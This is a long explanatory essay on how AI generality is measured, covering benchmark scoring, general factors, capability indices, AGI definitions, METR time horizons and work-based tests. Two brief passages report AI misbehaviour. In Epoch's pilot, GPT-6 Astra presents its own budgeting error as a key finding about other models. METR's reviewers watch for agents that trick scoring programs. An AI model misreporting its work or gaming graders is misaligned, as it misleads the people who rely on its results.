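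The 86% is not evidence that people are more reliable, because no comparable human score exists. Nobody asked the human testers to answer every variant four times. They answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136. The team also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The exam does show that models still fail at some things people find easy, which matters for any definition of AGI that sets a minimum for every ability.

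### Sudden "emergent" abilities

All-or-nothing scoring is also central to a dispute about how abilities appear as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, scores on some arithmetic problems were close to zero for versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters, then rose abruptly at that size. Such jumps suggested that general abilities might arrive without warning.

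Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a five-digit answer earns credit only if every digit is right. If larger models get each digit right 50%, 70% and then 90% of the time, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden gain even though the underlying skill improved steadily. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which requires an exact match.

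Scoring doesn't explain every sudden rise in performance. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even with scoring rules that gave partial credit. Some abilities therefore do seem to have a threshold, but a sudden rise in a benchmark score is still poor evidence of a new general ability until researchers have tried a more gradual measure. Steady progress can be just as important in practice, since a user who needs all five digits of an answer gets little benefit from a model that usually gets four right.

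### Whether the test measures the right thing

Even when a model consistently answers new questions correctly, its score may be weak evidence of the ability people care about. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. CASP has high construct validity for the narrow ability of predicting protein structures, because its score directly compares AlphaFold's predictions with structures determined in the laboratory. Reasoning has no comparable direct measure, and a benchmark named after it may mostly reward knowledge or careful reading.

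In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how the articles defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Many of the benchmarks target abilities whose definitions are vague or disputed, and only about 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review ends with a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

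The scores of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon on the whole-group measure of *Humanity's First Exam* differ by about one point, but each has a margin of error of more than five points, so we can't tell from the exam which model is more reliable.

Errors in the official answers are a more basic threat to validity. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult questions written by experts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. A model that solved all 99 correctly would score only about 84% on them. A perfect score would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the official answers before, since that is the most likely way to match 16 wrong ones.

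## Statistics of test scores: ability profiles and a general factor

The faults of any one benchmark matter less when many different benchmarks give consistent results. Psychologists have studied human intelligence through correlations between test scores for more than a century, and researchers now apply the same statistical methods to AI models.

### How psychologists infer general intelligence

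In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains the pattern. The invented scores below illustrate his reasoning.

| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 15 | 18 | 17 |
| Ben | 15 | 18 | 12 | 15 |
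| Cara | 12 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Dan | 9 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Eve | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores rise and fall together. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for perfect opposition. In this table it is 0.7 for vocabulary and puzzles and 0.6 for each of the other two pairs. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that captures the most variation between people. Here the best weights are nearly equal, so the sum ranks people as their averages do, and it captures 76% of the variation. If the three tests were unrelated, it would capture only about a third.

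This weighted sum is the general factor. Some researchers calculate it by factor analysis and others by the closely related principal component analysis, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the second method gives

share of variation captured = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, write that mental tests in people correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. For ten tests that correlate at 0.45, the formula gives about 50%.

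Different sets of tests given to people produce nearly the same general factor, which predicts education and job performance, according to the evidence reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer separates the correlations between test scores, which are well established, from the theory that a single mental capacity causes them.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could alone cause the correlations. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6, even though no general ability exists.

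A general factor also describes how the members of a group differ, not how able they are. If everyone in the table lost five points on every test, the factor would be the same. A test that everyone fails adds nothing to it, because the scores don't vary. A strong factor among AI models is therefore compatible with all of them being weak, or all of them lacking the same ability. Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed that "AGI" should mean this pattern of correlations, at whatever level of performance, but few people have that definition in mind when they ask whether AGI has arrived.

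### General factors in AI models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on the same 12 tests. They began with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, since hundreds of variants of one model would add little information. Scores on the tests correlated positively, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Larger models scored higher on it, with diminishing returns. But several of the tests came from MMLU, a single collection of exam questions, and their similarity may have strengthened the factor. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, as when one student scores higher than another because of more study.

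*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a stronger factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

The research organization Epoch AI found a weaker general factor in a larger and more varied collection of benchmarks. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in scores. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so the analysis fills each gap using the scores of similar models. This may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

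Correlated scores on very different tests are better evidence of a general ability than correlated scores on two math exams. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as math and coding. The small gap is evidence for a broad factor. However, Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover many years of models, because a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost everything.

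Other researchers have found more than one factor. *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Some disagreement is expected because the result depends on which models and tests the researchers include.

### Why the factor weakened

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the factor changes as models develop. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models that all had scores on the same five benchmarks. These cover general knowledge, school math, competition math, programming and graduate-level science.

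The general factor captured 90% of the variation among these models, but much of that came from progress over time. Krakauer therefore predicted each model's benchmark scores from its release date and analyzed only how far its actual scores were above or below those predictions. He also separately analyzed two shorter periods, in which models differ less in age.

| Models | Number | Share captured by the general factor |
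|---|---|---|
| All, original scores | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The 77% that remains after removing the trend shows that progress over time isn't the only source of the factor. Models that were better than others of their time at one thing were usually better at the other things too.

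Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to changes in how companies built their models. In the first period, they all used much the same method, training larger networks on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they began to specialize, for example by training some models heavily on code, and to use designs in which different parts of a network handle different inputs. After September 2024, models trained to reason at length pulled ahead on competition math and science. The factor's share fell to 64% in that last period, but the set of benchmarks was slightly different and only four models had the necessary scores.

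This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With seven models in each period, a few unusual ones could account for much of the change. A statistical test detected a change in early 2024, but Krakauer cautions that the test compares overlapping groups of models and can register the general trend as a change in structure. His checks confirm one factor in both periods but never a second. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. When scores bunch near the top, correlations tend to fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

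Krakauer also suggests that models have begun using tools such as code interpreters for routine work, which changes what the factor measures. The factor's makeup shifted most when DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample. But removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample shifts it almost as much, so one unusual model may be responsible. Krakauer also notes that the benchmarks were designed to test models without tools.

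His claim that skills trade off against one another is weaker still. After subtracting the general factor, he finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and infers that improving at one skill makes a model worse at another. But the subtraction alone would produce this result. It leaves only how far each model is above or below its own overall level on each test, and those differences must roughly cancel out. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation has to be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25.

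Krakauer concludes that AI is developing away from AGI, in the sense of a single factor, and toward a more varied set of abilities. But a weaker factor doesn't mean individual models have become less general. If every model had a perfect score on every test, the scores would not vary and there would be no factor. Between his two periods, the average model got much better across the five benchmarks while the factor weakened.

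### A factor without general ability

Spending alone could produce a general factor. Suppose that skills in law and chemistry have nothing in common, but developers buy more training data for both every year. If the best model scores 30 in law and 20 in chemistry in the first year, 50 and 40 in the second, and 70 and 60 in the third, the two skills correlate perfectly. Removing the trend over time doesn't fully solve the problem, because companies with very different budgets may release models in the same month.

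Shared training data is another possible cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on a larger or cleaner collection will know more law and more chemistry, and may also have been trained on more leaked test questions in both. The choice of tests matters too. If ten benchmarks all consist of written questions with short answers, a model that is good at that format will do better on all ten.

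Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want all of them. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, looked like a product of the contingent world. Early language models looked more like products of the deep one, because training on ordinary web text let them beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

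Both worlds predict a strong general factor, so finding one barely changes the odds between them. Epoch AI finds the second component in its data, which it calls "Claudiness", slightly more informative. Models that score high on it, mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, are good at acting through software but relatively weak at vision and advanced math. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work evidently didn't make its models exceptional at math. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, though the component is only borderline significant.

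A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, the deep explanation would gain support. Outsiders can't easily find such a benchmark, because they don't know what data the models were trained on.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also uses the agreement between benchmarks to put models on one scale, even if they have never taken the same test. The idea resembles comparing two chess players who have never met but have both played a third. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

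expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Ho and colleagues estimated the values of C, D and α that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

They fixed the scale with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The difference is small because WinoGrande is too easy to separate strong models, which requires harder benchmarks.

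The public index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. On this scale, Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162, give or take about three points. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above that trend.

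These values are good evidence that the best models have improved across many benchmarks, but not that a single general ability exists, because the formula assumes one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, and say they chose one for simplicity. It predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but with some consistent errors. For example, Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying places in images. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its influence on the results without any change in the models.

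The index has no maximum and no point that marks human ability, so no value on it could show that AGI has arrived. Even the distances between values depend on the chosen formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares these distances to those between IQ scores, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

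A model can also score high on the index and still lack a particular ability. In July 2026, when the leading models were above 160, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on a test in which models repeatedly played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI found little evidence that they learned from experience.

ARC-AGI-3 scores provide a rough check on what the index can predict. Claude Opus 4.6 has an index of 155 and scored 0.5% under the standard conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol has 161 and scored 7.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has 174 and scored 81.2%. Both measures rank the models in the same order, as they would if one ability lay behind both. But three models are a tiny sample, and the higher-scoring models are also newer, so general progress could explain the match.

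### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of abilities instead of looking for one factor. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow skills below those.

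The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. The table shows a typical task for each ability and the points GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
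| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

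A third of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 comes from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not take in images or sound. Most of the rest comes from reasoning and mathematics. Neither model earned any points for storing new memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

The totals depend on judgments about grading and weighting. The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also means that people grade the systems themselves and may reach different results. The abilities are weighted equally, so speed counts as much as reasoning. Leaving speed out would raise GPT-5's total to 60%.

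Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models, and both are now old. A 2026 model would probably do better at on-the-spot reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people needed. Such a model may still lose points on vision, because misread images cause most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam*.

Memory scores are harder to predict because they depend on which methods the graders allow. A model can save notes and read them the next day, which may be enough to summarize yesterday's story. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Their examples are giving a model a huge amount of text because it can't store memories, and a search engine because it misremembers facts. They argue that such methods become impractical when a task requires weeks of accumulated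 experience. If so, the fair test is a task that lasts for weeks. Denying points to a system that passes such a test because it used notes would mean no longer defining AGI by what a system can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve 100% for someone highly proficient in every area, so many educated adults would score lower. A total like 57% would be easier to interpret if it were compared with people's scores, as Google DeepMind wants to do in its own framework of cognitive abilities.

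### Averages that hide a missing ability

A total of 90% could belong to a system that is perfect at nine abilities and has no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average instead. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, whereas Fourati thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area. The alternative is a family of averages:

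M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The two invented systems below have the same arithmetic mean.

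| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on four abilities | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 98, 98, 2, 2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 14 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 3.9 |

Fourati's final measure averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure, compared with an arithmetic mean of 27%. GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58% (one point above its published total).

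The objection to simple averages is sound, but the new numbers depend heavily on an arbitrary technical choice. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing them with 1% would have given about 39, a larger change than most real improvements would produce.

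The measure also treats a low score on a very hard test as a missing ability. In a second example, Fourati applies it to 17 benchmarks, including two math contests. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on one and 1% on the other. The model clearly doesn't lack mathematical ability, but the 1% lowers its result as if it did. The measure makes most sense when each score reflects an essential ability and the top mark represents an ordinary human standard, as the ten-ability profile is meant to ensure.

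Versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and Fourati notes that the model's 24% is closer to that range than 58% is. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. A simpler approach is to report the arithmetic mean together with the lowest score, which for GPT-5 would be 57% and 0%.

### Where AlphaFold would fall

AlphaFold can't take most of these tests. It would score close to zero under the ten-ability definition, which doesn't include predicting protein structures, and on every version of Fourati's average. The Epoch Capabilities Index can't include it without results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

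Specialists like AlphaFold also show how much a general factor depends on the systems in the sample. If three specialists, one each for proteins, Go and speech, score 100 on their own task and 0 on the other two, every pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5 and no general factor appears. The studies of language models find a general factor partly because nearly all the systems they include were built to do many things.

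### Whether tests for people suit machines

Psychologists can infer a lot about a person from a short test because they already know how human abilities are related. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits, for example, usually has a good short-term memory for other things too. A computer can store a million digits without being able to follow a conversation. Even a language model may get the same result as a person through a different process, and that result may not predict the same other abilities, so researchers have to establish construct validity again for machines.

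The human groups of abilities may not carry over to language models either. The human theory separates specialized knowledge from reading and writing, but in the 591 models of Ilić and Gignac the two merged into one factor. Ilić and Gignac also classify school math problems as reasoning and programming as specialized knowledge, but in Krakauer's small sample these two tests stay closely linked after he subtracts the general factor.

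Human tests also leave out much of what nearly every person can do, because a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help to compare people. Machines may fail at those things, as *Humanity's First Exam* showed with pictures of coffee mugs. *ADELE technical blog* suggests that AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults. Hendrycks and colleagues partly do this by including simple tasks such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Their list can be a useful checklist even if the theory behind it doesn't describe machines, because someone who relies on a system needs to know that it forgets, whatever the reason.

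## Observed work and research: what deployed systems accomplish

People mostly use AI systems to get work done, and success at work can show abilities that success on a test can't. A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and someone already knows the answer. A work task may take days, its instructions may leave out things that everyone in the office knows, and the worker has to judge when the result is good enough. Errors also do more damage at work than on a test, because a wrong assumption early in a project can ruin everything that depends on it.

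Epoch AI's staff saw such an error when they gave leading models some of their own work to do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Measuring tasks by how long people need

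METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR starts by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cases in which the agent tricked the program instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

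log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means success declines faster as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success, respectively.

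In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. A month later METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 could therefore be as low as 11 hours 36 minutes.

The two horizons are far apart because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and at 50% they are even. On the February figures, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about 31%, so it takes nearly four doublings to get from the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, compared with two if each doubling halved the odds.

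Such a gradual decline suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If failures came only from random slips at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is about 14 times as long. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, support this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

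### How far to trust the horizons

METR's task set is now too easy for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the set contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added longer, more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), where it also warned that measurement is becoming more difficult.

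The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each of the 228 tasks in the earlier set, and that for 29% of tasks METR had to use an expert's figure instead. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a project than someone who works on it every day. Leaving out failed attempts lowers the times, since those who gave up might have needed the longest.

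In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much these problems matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which METR estimated in January at about 197 days, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The rate of progress on these tasks is therefore better established than any particular horizon.

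However, equal steps in the horizon don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

Long time horizons are also limited evidence of generality, because nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but horizons of different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

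### Horizons inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons in everyday work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. Naam compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compares the same model in both settings, the gap narrows to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

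These ratios are less certain than they look, because the 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement. Naam derived it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it is beyond the range METR considered reliable. Some real requests may also be impossible because they rest on a mistake nobody can work around, an objection Naam addresses. If a fifth of all requests were like this, no worker could succeed at more than 80% of them, however short they were. The direction of the difference is still believable, because METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

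OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The 50% horizon for this work is therefore probably around two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon implied by Naam's figures. The gap between the two horizons is wide in practice, as it is in METR's tests.

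In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, so it is compatible with the 46% success rate, though an employer would probably expect a human intern to finish more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon.

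### Tests based on professional work

Several benchmarks use tasks from a much wider range of occupations, the kind of evidence that OpenAI's economic definition of AGI requires. In GDPval, as *ShellBench* (2026) describes it, experts compare a model's work with a professional's in 44 occupations without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and a comment on Hong and colleagues' article gives its results. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether an agent can work across several business programs, such as a customer database, an inbox and a calendar. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) contains more than 1,000 tasks designed with over 250 industry experts.

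| Test | Standard for success | Results |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts like the AI's work at least as much as the professional's | GPT-5.2, from late 2025: 70.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | The whole project meets a professional standard | Best agent, around the end of 2025: 2.5% |
| AutomationBench | The right data ends up in the right programs | Best models in April 2026: below 10%; GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% |
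| Agents' Last Exam | The agent passes every part of the task | Average on the hardest tier, June 2026: below 1% |
| Epoch AI's own work | The result is good enough to accept from an employee | October 2026: 65% of requirements met by the two best models; November: no model met the full standard |

GPT-5's results depend heavily on the standard used. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports that GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of comparisons on GDPval, but it completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Nearly half of all failures on those projects were finished work that wasn't good enough, and more than a third were unfinished or unusable files. Towards AI concludes from GPT-5.2's score that AI has gone from "skilled intern" to "senior manager" in many areas. GDPval can't support that conclusion, because a manager's job includes deciding what work to do.

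The Remote Labor Index results are about a year old and probably well below what current agents can do. The *Agents' Last Exam* figure also understates the best systems' performance, because it averages many combinations of models and harnesses.

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and a person would still have to find and fix what the models missed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a November test of those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although the two named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

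Eleven tasks from one research organization can't represent work in general. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, so the test leaves out at least one part of the job that AI can already do. In a similar exercise in February, the models had failed every task.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) recommends concentrating tests on the fields where the best models will have the most impact, such as chip design and biology. Its benchmark deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate. This suits a buyer deciding which model is worth its price, but it makes the benchmark less useful for judging generality, which also depends on how models perform in fields where they have less impact. Results were uneven even within the chosen fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but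 did badly at software engineering.

Experienced users judge the models more favorably. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His examples include a video, made from a single prompt, that he judges to be at the level of a human expert. But he had asked for the most impressive thing Fable 5.2 could make, so the video shows how good its work can be, while Epoch AI's tasks give a better idea of how good it usually is. His definition also excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them.

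### Research mathematics and office work

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, where the tasks resemble ordinary office work. The two tests have different scales, so the gap doesn't measure how much better Astra is at mathematics. The lower score on office tasks is still surprising, because a person who could solve the mathematics problems could presumably learn to update a customer database.

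The public version of AutomationBench has 600 tasks, with 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The agent has to find out how to operate the programs, follow a company's rules and ignore misleading records. According to *AssetForge* (2026), the agent earns credit only if everything is correct at the end. Small error rates compound under this rule. If each task had ten independent requirements and an agent met each requirement 91.5% of the time, it would complete about 41% of the tasks.

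A mathematics problem states everything the solver needs to know apart from mathematics itself, and someone writing a proof can find a gap by rereading it. A business task, however, may depend on a rule in a document that the agent has not opened, and an agent that overlooks the rule gets no warning.

### Proofs of open problems

Answering FrontierMath questions also differs from research, because somebody already knows the answers. By late 2026, AI systems had solved problems that nobody had solved before. Contamination can't explain these results, since no training data could have included the solutions.

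The clearest account of who did what concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. For n numbers, the obvious method takes about n³ steps and a cleverer one takes about n². Many computer scientists had assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2, and used this assumption to argue that other problems were also hard. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. They also refuted the corresponding assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

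According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The practical gain is tiny, since for a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves only about 1% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer. The result matters because it disproved the assumption using an idea that specialists had missed.

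In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. The proof is very strong evidence of what people and AI can now achieve in mathematics. How much credit the model deserves depends on who chose the approach, found the decisive steps and repaired the mistakes.

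OpenAI also published two results on the gaps between primes when it launched Astra, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Solving several unrelated problems is better evidence of breadth than solving one, although most of these problems are mathematical.

### General reasoning or strength where success can be checked

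AlphaFold 2 also solved a problem that experts could not, yet few people call it general. The problem had a clear measure of success, as does mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. Reinforcement learning works best in such fields because a program can score millions of attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to use for tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

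In METR's November update, models did much worse at tasks that require judgment. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that month, METR (2026) had described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models do better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that require judgment.

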